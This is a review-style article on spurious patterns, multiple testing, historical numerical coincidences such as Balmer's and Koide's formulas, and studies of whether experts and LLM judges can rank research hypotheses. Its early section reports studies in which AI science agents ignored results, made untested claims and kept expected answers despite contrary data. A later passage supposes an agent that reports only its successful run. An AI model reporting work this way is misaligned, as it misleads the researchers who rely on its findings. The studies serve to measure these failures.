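The controls for this task varied the evidence for a connection. GPT-5.2's average rating was 2.55 when the timing counted against a connection, for example because the promotion decision came before the emails. It was 6.24 for the original stories, where the timing was only suggestive, and 6.98 when records directly showed a connection. So the model responded to evidence, but it rated suggestive timing almost as highly as proof. It also averaged 6.17 over a wider set of ten stories, so the result did not depend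 on the bed and breakfast story.

Asking the models to think step by step helped somewhat. The gap between models and people shrank from 31 to 20 percentage points for the groups and from 9 to 6 for the companies. Ratings of connection fell from about 24% above the human average to 11% above. More specific instructions did not always solve the problem. When Mai and colleagues told three smaller models to compare only proportions and explained how to calculate them, the DeepSeek model chose the smaller group 50% of the time, but Llama did so only 25%.

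### Agents that ignore their own results

A false pattern does less harm if the model drops it when the evidence goes against it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using agents that could run experiments. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, and their tasks were mostly from chemistry and materials science. In one task, an agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated solution by adding chemicals and observing the colours and solids that formed.

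The team analysed the agents' reasoning in a sample of these runs (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). The agent ignored a result at least once in 68% of the sampled runs and made a claim that it did not test in 53%. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26% and never updated a belief in 71%.

The 26% figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all runs, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and needed no revision. A long run also gives an agent many chances to ignore a result, and there is no comparable figure for human chemists. Agents ignored results most often, in 82% of runs, on routine tasks, where there may have been little to learn from the results. But the rate was still 60% on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, where ignoring a result is harder to excuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5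 labelled the steps, although it was also one of the models under test. On 25 runs that people checked, its labels agreed with theirs 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with one another.

Ríos-García and colleagues tried two common ways of connecting a model to its tools, and the choice made little difference to success. A more specific structure may help. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent that only planned its work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence but never stated a belief and updated it. With a protocol that recorded its belief in each hypothesis, the agent revised its beliefs both up and down and tied each revision to a piece of evidence.

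### Newer models

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The agents answered 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. Zhang and Li then edited the data, either removing the evidence for the correct answer or changing it to support a different one.

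In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset and asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway, because it was "the only option left". With the evidence removed, the Claude agents stated in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" helped, as permission to find nothing had in the number series test. The agents then gave the original answer less than half as often, and they did no worse on the unedited data.

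When the data supported a different answer, the Claude agents switched to it in 61% of runs. Opus 5.5 did so in 59% and the GPT-5.6 models in 63% and 65%, so newer models still often fail to follow the evidence. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict well-known facts, but in most of the runs where the agent kept the old answer, it did not mention any conflict.

The agents seem to have relied on what they already knew about the genes. The Claude agents answered 83% of the questions correctly even without any data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the changed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, but familiar names led them to report the pattern they expected. A pattern that a model finds in data about well-known genes is therefore weaker evidence than the same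 pattern found with the names hidden.

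## When is a striking coincidence more than chance?

When many hypotheses are tested, some false ones will look convincing by chance, even if nobody misreads the data. If 20 false hypotheses each have a 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Chance results also get more striking as the number of hypotheses grows. The best result among 100 false hypotheses will typically be one that chance produces about once in 100 tries, while the best among a million will be one that chance produces about once in a million. Someone who sees only the best result therefore needs to know how many hypotheses were tested to judge whether it is impressive.

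### Base rates

The odds of a hypothesis are its chance of being true divided by its chance of being false. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on those odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × Bayes factor

Bayes factor = chance of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which one in a thousand is true. A test passes 80% of the true ones (its power) and 5% of the false ones. A pass has a Bayes factor of 80 ÷ 5, or 16, so it raises the odds that a hypothesis is true from 1:999 to 16:999, a probability of only 1.6%. The table shows what happens to the hypotheses over three independent tests.

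| Tests passed | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 80% |

The later rounds add only about 540 tests to the original 10,000, but about half of the true hypotheses fail along the way.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose 1% of the false hypotheses pass every time because all three tests share a flaw, such as the same contaminated cells. The first round would give the same results as before, but after three rounds, only about 5% of the hypotheses that passed all three would be true.

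Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used the same reasoning to derive a formula for the share of positive findings that are true:

share true = (1 − β)R ÷ [(1 − β)R + α]

Here R is the number of true relationships for every false one among those tested, 1 − β is the power and α is the false positive rate. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that this is Bayes' rule with a Bayes factor of (1 − β)/α. Ioannidis gave the example of a study that tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, when about ten are linked and the power is 60%. A variant that just passes the 5% threshold has a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cited a survey of 166 links between genes and diseases, each studied at least three times, of which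 only six replicated consistently.

Ioannidis also allowed for bias, meaning that researchers report some failed analyses as successes. In the example above, if they do this with 10% of failures, the share of hypotheses that are true after passing one test drops from 1.6% to 0.6%. Without this bias, the share drops to about 0.25% if ten teams test every hypothesis and people hear only that at least one team succeeded. An AI agent that repeats a test ten times and reports only a successful run has the same effect.

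Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that this model greatly understates how much evidence studies can provide. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply under the same title, answered that the formulas work with any threshold, not just 5%. The strength of the result matters a great deal when screening AI hypotheses. If the test had a false positive rate of one in 100,000 and still had 80% power, about 99% of the hypotheses that passed it once would be true.

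### Where else could the pattern have appeared?

A false positive rate describes one test chosen in advance, but people often notice a pattern first and then ask how unlikely it was. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) gives the example of a card player who finds all four queens in a hand of 13 cards, which has a 0.26% chance of happening. But four kings or four jacks would have been just as surprising, and the chance of getting all four cards of some rank is about 3%.

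Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. When they search for a new particle without knowing its mass, they look for an excess of events at any mass in a range. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, proposed a quick way to estimate the trial factor, which is the chance of a random excess anywhere in the range divided by the chance of an equally striking one at one particular mass. For the Higgs boson, the ATLAS experiment put the chance at 1.7 in a billion for one mass and 1.7 in ten million for the whole range. The trial factor was therefore about 100, and the evidence was still very strong after accounting for it.

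Neighbouring masses share much of their data, so the trial factor isn't simply the number of masses tried. Likewise, fifty rewordings of one hypothesis don't count as fifty separate tries. Physicists can measure the effect of searching many masses directly by simulating many datasets that contain no new particle, running the entire search on each, and counting how often it finds something at least as striking as the real result.

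Researchers correcting for the look-elsewhere effect have to decide what counts as "elsewhere". In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) note that a graduate student may count only the masses in one search, while the head of the laboratory could count every search by every experiment there. They recommend that researchers state which definition they used.

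The particle physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated in 1968 that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps in graphs every year, enough for chance alone to produce several with odds of one in 32,000. Physicists now usually claim a discovery only if the probability of such an accident is below about one in 3.5 million, which at Rosenfeld's rate would allow one accident every 35 years. Grosso and colleagues also retell a story about a program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed his own.

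### One test can hide many

Researchers can raise their false positive rate even if they run only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of whether setting mathematics questions in the context of health care or the military affects Democrats and Republicans differently. The difference might appear only among men, which would fit the theory that men are more ideological, or only among women, which would fit the theory that women are more sensitive to context. A researcher who sees the data and then runs the one test that seems sensible would have run a different test if the data had been different, so the false positive rate is higher than the nominal 5%.

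Gelman and Loken think this happened in a real study of arm size and politics. The study did not find that men with bigger arms were more opposed to redistributing wealth, but reported that the link between arm size and opposition was stronger among men of higher social status. Gelman and Loken don't accuse the researchers of searching for a result, and think it reasonable to refine a hypothesis after seeing the data. But the refined hypothesis then needs to be tested on new data. The same applies to an AI agent that examines a dataset and writes up one well-argued analysis.

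### Regularities that have to exist

Some regularities appear in any large enough collection of data. The row of digits 01100110 contains no three equal digits at equal distances, but adding either a 0 or a 1 at the end creates such a trio. In fact, every row of nine zeros and ones contains one. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, extend this point with two theorems:

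- Van der Waerden's theorem guarantees that a long enough row, made from a fixed set of digits, contains equally spaced repeats of one digit, as many as anyone cares to specify.
- Ramsey's theorem concerns relations. Suppose a rule sorts every pair of records in a database into one of a few types. If the database is large enough, it must contain a group of records, of any size chosen in advance, in which all the pairs have the same type. The theorem also covers groups of three or more.

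Both theorems hold for random data, so such a regularity can result from the size of a database alone. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and argue that most correlations in very large databases are spurious.

The theorems refute the idea that enough data can replace theory, but they are less useful for judging a particular finding. The proofs guarantee long patterns only in databases far larger than any real one. The claim about most correlations also counts all possible databases equally, whereas real data come from processes that may have a structure. Ordinary multiple testing produces false patterns in much smaller datasets. A table of 1,000 unrelated variables contains 499,500 pairs, and about 25,000 of them would pass a test with a 5% false positive rate.

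### Judging numerical coincidences

Numerical coincidences are a good place to study this problem because it is possible to count the digits that match. If someone tries N formulas whose values are spread over a factor of ten or so, the number that match a given measurement to d digits by chance is roughly

N × 10^(−d)

A match to four digits is impressive after trying ten formulas but unremarkable after trying 10,000. Programs that search for formulas, such as the Ramanujan Machine, can try far more than that.

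In a very short 1951 paper, Friedrich Lenz noted that the proton is almost exactly 6π⁵ times as heavy as the electron. The match is good to one part in 50,000. There are 14,641 formulas that multiply powers of 2, 3, 5 and π with whole-number exponents from −5 to 5, and roughly 1,100 of them have values within the factor of ten around the measured ratio of 1,836. The chance that at least one of these would match as well as Lenz's formula is about 2%. But physics has dozens of such constants, and if people tried the same formulas on fifty of them, we would expect about one match this good by chance.

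In 1990 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a way to judge such formulas. Good, in *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, used "numerology" without any mystical meaning, for a formula that nobody has explained. He suggested asking these questions:

1. Did the formula agree with the measurements when it first appeared?
2. Does it agree with the latest measurements?
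3. Has its accuracy improved or got worse since then?
4. How many digits does it get right?
5. How simple is it?
6. How likely was it to be correct, leaving the measurements aside?
7. If it agrees with the measurements now, will it probably continue to?
8. Does it belong to a set of similar formulas that also work?

Good combined some of these into a score, the number of correct digits minus the formula's complexity. A complexity of 4 means roughly that the formula is one of 10,000 equally simple ones. A positive score therefore means that we would expect fewer than one match by chance. Of seven formulas for the proton–electron ratio, only Lenz's had a positive score, 4.7 − 3.8 = 0.9. One by the astronomer Arthur Eddington scored −3.5.

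The score usefully penalises complicated formulas, but Good admitted that his measure of complexity was subjective. A positive score also doesn't guarantee that a match is more than chance. Measurements have shown that Lenz's formula is not exact, and there is no accepted reason why it should even be close. Good gave odds of roughly ten to one in favour of his own formula for the difference between the neutron and proton masses, but later measurements differ from it by more than ten times their uncertainty.

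### Five coincidences as they looked at the time

**Balmer's formula.** In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off:

wavelength = 364.56 nanometres × m² ÷ (m² − 4)

Setting m to 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives the four lines Balmer knew, each to within about one part in 40,000. One line is enough to fix the constant, which leaves three matches that could have failed. The chance of a wrong formula matching all three so closely is roughly one in ten trillion, so even a billion tries would probably not produce one. Setting m to 7 gives a fifth line that Balmer had not heard of. A colleague told him that others had already measured it, along with several more, and these fitted well too. The formula does very well on Good's questions, although nobody could explain it until 1913. Good notes that after someone showed Niels Bohr the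 formula, he introduced the quantum rule in his model of the atom to explain it.

The Titius–Bode law is a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun that Johann Titius noticed in 1766 and Johann Bode later made famous. If the Earth's distance is 10, the rule gives 4, 7, 10, 16, 28, 52 and 100. The six planets known at the time were at about 3.9, 7.2, 10, 15.2, 52 and 95, with nothing at 28. The next number is 196, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 192. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, at 27.7.

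An astronomer in 1801 could reasonably have rated the law highly, since it was simple and had made two successful predictions. But the law gives a distance of 388 for Neptune, discovered in 1846, and the actual distance is 301. Most astronomers now treat the law as a coincidence or as a rough result of the way planets space themselves out. Good's count of digits would have justified caution even in 1801. The predictions for Uranus and Ceres were right to about 1.7 and 2.0 digits, which add up to fewer than Balmer's formula got right for a single spectral line.

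**Eddington's 137.** The fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, is close to 1/137. In 1929 Eddington argued that its inverse should be exactly 136, the number of independent entries in a symmetric 16-by-16 table. When measurements favoured 137, he changed the argument to add one. The match was weak evidence because every number is within 0.5 of a whole number, so any number near 137 will match one to within about 0.4%. The revision weakened it further, since the theory could apparently accommodate either value. Measurements now put the inverse at 137.036.

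**Koide's formula.** In the early 1980s the physicist Yoshio Koide proposed a relation between the masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau:

mₑ + m_μ + m_τ = ⅔ × (√mₑ + √m_μ + √m_τ)²

Koide (2018) recalls in *What Physics Does The Charged Lepton Mass Relation Tell Us?* that his formula relating the charged lepton masses predicted a tau mass of 1776.97 MeV. The measured value was then 1784.2 ± 3.2 MeV, so the prediction was more than two standard errors too low. According to Rivero and Gsponer (2008) in *The strange formula of Dr. Koide*, Koide added a correction to make the formula fit. In 1992, a much better measurement gave about 1777.0 MeV, and the correction was no longer necessary.

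This success is hard to dismiss because nobody could have adjusted the original formula to fit a measurement that had not yet been made. If the old measurement's stated uncertainty was right, the chance that the true mass would fall within 0.3 MeV of Koide's value was about 0.6%. If the real uncertainty was twice as large, the chance was about 2%. A match this unlikely is good evidence if Koide's was the only such prediction, but weaker evidence if physicists had published many such formulas.

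Other formulas match the tau mass. *Predicting the tauon mass* discusses one that multiplies the muon mass by 351, subtracts 136 times the electron mass and multiplies the result by 6/125, giving 1776.80. *Empirical Relationships among Lepton and Quark Masses* obtains 1776.81 in another way and states that some of its assumptions are fairly arbitrary. The current measurement is about 1776.93, with an uncertainty of 0.09, and excludes none of the three.

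The formula also has a theoretical problem. Koide explains that a theory of this kind should apply to masses that change with energy, but the formula is off by about 0.2% for those and almost exact for the masses physicists measure directly. *Family Gauge Symmetry as an Origin of Koide's Mass Formula* (2009) reported that no earlier attempt had produced a realistic model that gives the formula with the required accuracy. Physicists have proposed mechanisms since, but there is still no accepted explanation.

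In 1978 the mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884 = 196,883 + 1. The number 196,884 is a coefficient of the j-function, which is important in number theory. The number 196,883 is the smallest number of dimensions in which there is a non-trivial action of the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries that mathematicians had not yet proved to exist.

On its own, this was weak evidence. A thousand well-known six-digit numbers form about 500,000 pairs, and we would expect one or two of those pairs to differ by no more than 1 purely by chance. But the extra 1 was not arbitrary, because every group also has a trivial action in one dimension. John Thompson then checked the next coefficient and found that

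21,493,760 = 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1

where 21,296,876 is the next dimension for the Monster. There are only 27 ways to add these three dimensions using each at most twice, so the chance of hitting a particular eight-digit number exactly was about one in a million. Later coefficients worked in a similar way. In 1979 John Conway and Simon Norton stated a general conjecture, which they called monstrous moonshine, and Richard Borcherds proved it in 1992.

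### Which features would have sorted them?

The best sign that a coincidence was more than chance was that the same rule, with nothing added, later matched new cases very precisely. Balmer's formula and McKay's observation soon did this. Koide's formula has had one such success, and Eddington's number had none. The Titius–Bode law matched two new cases, but only roughly, and a rough match is more likely to happen by chance.

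Simplicity was less helpful, since the Titius–Bode law and Lenz's formula are both simple. Having a theory did not help at all in these cases. Eddington had an elaborate one, and Koide's formula came from a model whose other predictions were wrong, while Balmer and McKay had no explanation. A mechanism that a language model attaches to a coincidence therefore deserves little weight.

But people remember these cases because of how they turned out. Nobody has a list of all the formulas that looked as good as Balmer's did in 1885, so five examples can't show how often such formulas succeed. Even someone who carefully allows for chance can reject a real pattern. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney noticed that the frequencies of three hydrogen lines are in the ratio 20:27:32. Ten years later, Arthur Schuster examined the spectra of other elements and found that simple ratios were about as common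 as chance would produce. Schuster's conclusion was reasonable, but Stoney's ratio was a real pattern that follows exactly from Balmer's formula.

### Counting an AI system's tries

When a person proposes a formula, readers can usually only guess how many others that person tried. An AI system can log every candidate it generates and discards, which gives at least part of the count. Without a log, a reader might take a match to four digits for a discovery. If the log shows that the program tried 10,000 formulas and reported this one, the match is about what chance would produce.

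The count is not enough because of forking paths. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, argues that calculating a valid false positive rate also requires knowing which analyses the researchers would have done if the data had been different. This is hard to find out about people, because they can't forget the data they have seen, but an AI system can be run afresh each time. A laboratory could shuffle the outcomes in a dataset to remove any real pattern, run the entire system on many shuffled versions, and count how often it reports something equally striking. Physicists do the same when they simulate data without a particle. This method can be expensive, and it may mislead if the model identifies the dataset and reproduces the published result from its training data.

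A log also records only what the system wrote down, so it can undercount the tries behind a hypothesis. Language models learn from text by people who tried many ideas and tended to publish the ones that seemed to work. A model asked about the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's might produce 6π⁵ on its first attempt, but people had already found that formula through a search that no log records. The model's internal calculations may also rule out alternatives before it writes anything. On the other hand, a hundred logged hypotheses may be variations on one idea, which would make the effective number of tries smaller than a hundred.

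There is no established way to calculate this number for a language model. Grosso and colleagues describe a similar problem in physics, where a flexible machine-learning program can fit accidental bumps anywhere in the data. The size of its hidden search depends partly on the program's design and how finely it can resolve the data.

The number of ideas searched matters less when researchers test a hypothesis on new data. If they fix the hypothesis before collecting the data, the earlier search cannot have selected it for matching accidents in those data. Passing the test in the first example would still multiply the odds by 16, whether the search covered ten ideas or ten million. Researchers can also plan a series of such tests to limit the overall rate of false positives. The size of the search still affects the odds before the test, because a hypothesis that stood out only by accident starts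 with no better odds than the rest of the batch.

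## Can experts or AI judges pick the good ideas in advance?

A laboratory can improve its odds before any test if a specialist or an LLM judge can sort the better hypotheses from the worse. An LLM judge is a language model asked to rate or compare ideas in a specialist's place. Many studies of such judges check only whether their judgements agree with people's opinions. A few compare the judgements with later experimental results.

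### What thousands of authors thought of AI hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the largest survey of opinions in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They selected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and invited each preprint's authors to take part. A language model extracted the puzzle, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses from each preprint. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses after seeing only the puzzle and the background. Each author received five of these to rate from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the author's own willingness to pursue them. The 6,749 participants supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

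These authors were unusually well informed, since they had just worked on the same puzzle. Many also knew how their own study had turned out, so their probability estimates may be better than an ordinary reviewer's for hypotheses close to the one they had tested. But they knew AI had written all five, and some may have been reacting to that.

Authors preferred hypotheses that seemed likely to be true. Each additional point an author gave a hypothesis for probability raised willingness to pursue it by about 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. An increase of 0.1 in similarity of meaning, on a measure where identical texts score 1, added another 0.13 points of willingness. Authors rated these similar hypotheses as more probable and more feasible, but less novel.

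Peirce would have given likelihood less weight than this, at least where tests are quick. But biology experiments are often slow and expensive, and Bao and colleagues suggest this is why the preference for likely ideas was strongest in biology and medicine.

Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they rated them about as novel, feasible and probable as junior scientists did. The average difference was small, at 0.16 points between the least and most cited scientists in a field. Most of it came from the social sciences, where the gap was about half a point, compared with less than 0.1 in biology. Senior scientists may be prejudiced against AI, or they may have less room for new projects, but in either case willingness to pursue an idea depends partly on who is asked.

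The "no" in the study's title refers partly to null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues counted only substantive ones, where the researcher actually expects no effect. Human authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where humans had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, who may have had preliminary results that pointed to no effect, but the gap remained when the models could search the web. Someone who wants a null hypothesis from a model should probably ask for one, just as the models in the number series test had to be told that "random" was an allowed answer.

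Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of this in 39 million papers from medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null statement had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing fits the survey, but other changes in what researchers study could also explain the rise.

### LLM judges and novelty scores

Bao and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same instructions as the authors and compared the ratings. The correlation was at most 0.35 on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The judges erred mainly by rating almost everything as fairly good, whereas the authors gave weak ideas low marks. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely helped.

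Two of the judges also rated the authors' own hypotheses, and both gave the AI hypotheses higher novelty scores (7.30 against 6.20, and 6.67 against 4.36). This may be bias in favour of machine-written text, but the authors did not rate their own hypotheses, so there are no human scores for comparison.

LLM judges did better when they compared two hypotheses directly, agreeing with the author's preference 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But their answers changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning. These judges date from 2025 and newer models may do better, but *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) found the same faults in leading models, whose judgements were close to chance, too favourable and bunched in the middle.

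Automatic measures of novelty were no better. All of them picked the hypothesis that the author thought more novel about as often as random guessing would. Some count the short word sequences an idea shares with its background text. Others measure how far apart the two are in meaning, or how improbable the idea's wording is according to a language model. A familiar idea in unfamiliar words can score highly on such measures, which is a problem for any system that uses them to choose what to test.

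Bao and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the authors' preferences. In biology it agreed with authors it had not seen on 69% of pairs for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. They compare these rates with how often independent reviewers of conference papers preferred the same paper, which was 61%. The results show that a model can learn some of what experts like, but the comparison doesn't show that it judges ideas better than a reviewer does, because the tasks were different.

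These numbers all measure opinions. Nobody in the study tested the hypotheses, so a judge that agreed with every author could still be wrong about which ones are true.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Two studies followed research ideas from initial review to results. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (how computers handle language) to write one idea each. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. The team put all the ideas into the same format and style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing their source.

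The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, giving them an average of 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. They rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be chance. The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Most of the researchers had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked them at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

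The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, and the halves agreed on whether the idea belonged in the top or bottom group 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best LLM judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time. When the team rewrote conference submissions as proposals and paired an accepted one with a rejected one, the same judge had picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, but little of that skill seems to have carried over to the new ideas. Si and colleagues also warned that an LLM judge could become more consistent than people by relying on irrelevant features.

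The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. It assigned them 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could adjust details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing which ideas came from AI.

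| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores.

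The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before the experiments, many reviewers wrote that an idea would be exciting *if it worked*. Afterwards, they could see whether it had beaten existing methods, and they noticed missing comparisons and how much computing some ideas needed. Six AI ideas had seemed exciting because they included large studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money. Leaving those six out did not change the result.

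Among ideas from the same source, first impressions hardly predicted later scores. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, it was −0.32, so the ideas that seemed more exciting at first tended to score worse later. These figures are imprecise: with 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 could reflect a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54. The experts may therefore have had some skill that the study was too small to detect.

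The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now old, so newer systems may well produce better ones. But the reviewers were no better at telling good ideas from bad ones when the ideas came from humans, so their difficulty was not due only to the AI.

### Predicting which idea will work

A researcher can ask a judge to predict a measurable result instead of giving a general rating. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that conference papers had compared on the same tasks. The judge reads a description of each method, without any results, and predicts which did better on most of the tasks. They trained GPT-4.1 to do this on 6,000 older pairs, let it search the earlier literature, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method appeared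 after the model's training data ended.

The trained system was right 77% of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with the same literature search. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer as wrong unless the model chose the same method both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25% under this rule. The untrained model may therefore have had some skill but also been swayed by the order, although Wen and colleagues describe its score as no better than guessing.

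Twenty-five experts also judged 45 pairs, with five experts per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair gap could be partly luck, but there is no evidence here that the experts did better than chance. They spent about nine minutes on each pair and might have done better with more time.

A harder test used 33 unpublished pairs, each comparing a new idea with an established method. Half of the new ideas came from an AI system. The system being tested judged 21 pairs correctly (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always favoring the established method would also have scored above 50%.

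*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). After training on past results, it was right on 77.1% of pairs under the same strict scoring. GPT-5, without that training, scored 61.1%. On pairs from outside language research, such as predicting the properties of molecules, both scored about 46%, which is better than the 25% expected from guessing afresh each time but far below the small model's score in its own field. Much of what a judge learns from past results seems to be specific to the field.

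The most recent models can predict some results without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Five models then predicted how much each change would raise or lower the program's score. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). If both predictions and results follow a bell curve, the change it rates highest in a large batch would, on average, beat an average change by about 70% as much as the best change would.

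This is the best evidence so far that a judge can do much better than guessing, but the conditions were favourable. The models had the exact code for each change. The tasks came from old public competitions, so successful solutions may have been in the training data. Bansal and colleagues also asked that half of the changes make the score worse, to get a wide range of results. Telling an intended improvement from an intended setback is probably easier than choosing among a hundred changes that were all meant to help. Even so, accuracy varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variation on one and 2% on another.

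Bansal and colleagues looked for signs that a model favours its own proposals and found none. Self-preference may be weaker when a judge predicts a number than when it rates a vague quality such as novelty. A record of earlier experiments may also improve a judge's predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) studies whether it does, including in settings where the model has no earlier results to learn from.

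### Do reviewers penalise novelty?

A judge might be accurate on ordinary ideas and still reject the unusual ones that would matter most. In an experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues asked 142 medical researchers to score 150 short research proposals with the authors' names hidden. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject terms had never appeared together in the literature. The more novel proposals tended to get lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own speciality, although the researchers in Bao's survey were keener on ideas like their own. People may be stricter about funding others' ideas than about what they might work on themselves.

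Low scores for novel proposals may be justified, since novel ideas might fail more often. In a 2017 study, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan tracked papers published in 2001, counting a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. The most novel papers had more varied outcomes than others. They were more likely to be among the most cited in their field, but recognition took longer, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. These results fit the view that novel research is risky but can be very influential, and reviewers who look mainly for likely success will undervalue it.

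Other evidence seems to show a preference for novelty. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, ideas that reviewers considered novel got much higher overall scores, while feasibility made almost no difference. In Bao's survey, novelty slightly increased willingness to pursue an idea after accounting for its probability. Reviewers may like ideas that feel fresh but doubt those that combine subjects nobody has combined before, because they have less basis for judging them.

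LLM judges may not correct this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that LLM-written reviews focus on technical soundness and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do.

### Learning taste from citations

Some developers try to teach models to predict which research will matter, an ability they call scientific taste. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations. Their best judge picked the more cited paper 82.7% of the time from the titles and abstracts alone. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. The trained judge was equally accurate on papers published after its training data ended.

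These figures are high, but the task was easier than judging an untested idea. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so the judge saw ideas that had already worked well enough to publish. Citations also partly measure how popular a topic is. If the most novel papers gain recognition slowly, a judge trained on early citations will learn to undervalue them.

Another approach tests whether AI ideas anticipate what researchers go on to study. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the literature on a topic up to some date and compared the models' ideas with later papers. Qwen2.5, an older open model, scored higher than GPT-4.1 but made broader forecasts. A broad forecast can match later work more easily, so the higher score doesn't show that Qwen2.5's ideas were more insightful. Even a precise match would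 show only that researchers took up the idea, and they may take up false ideas too.

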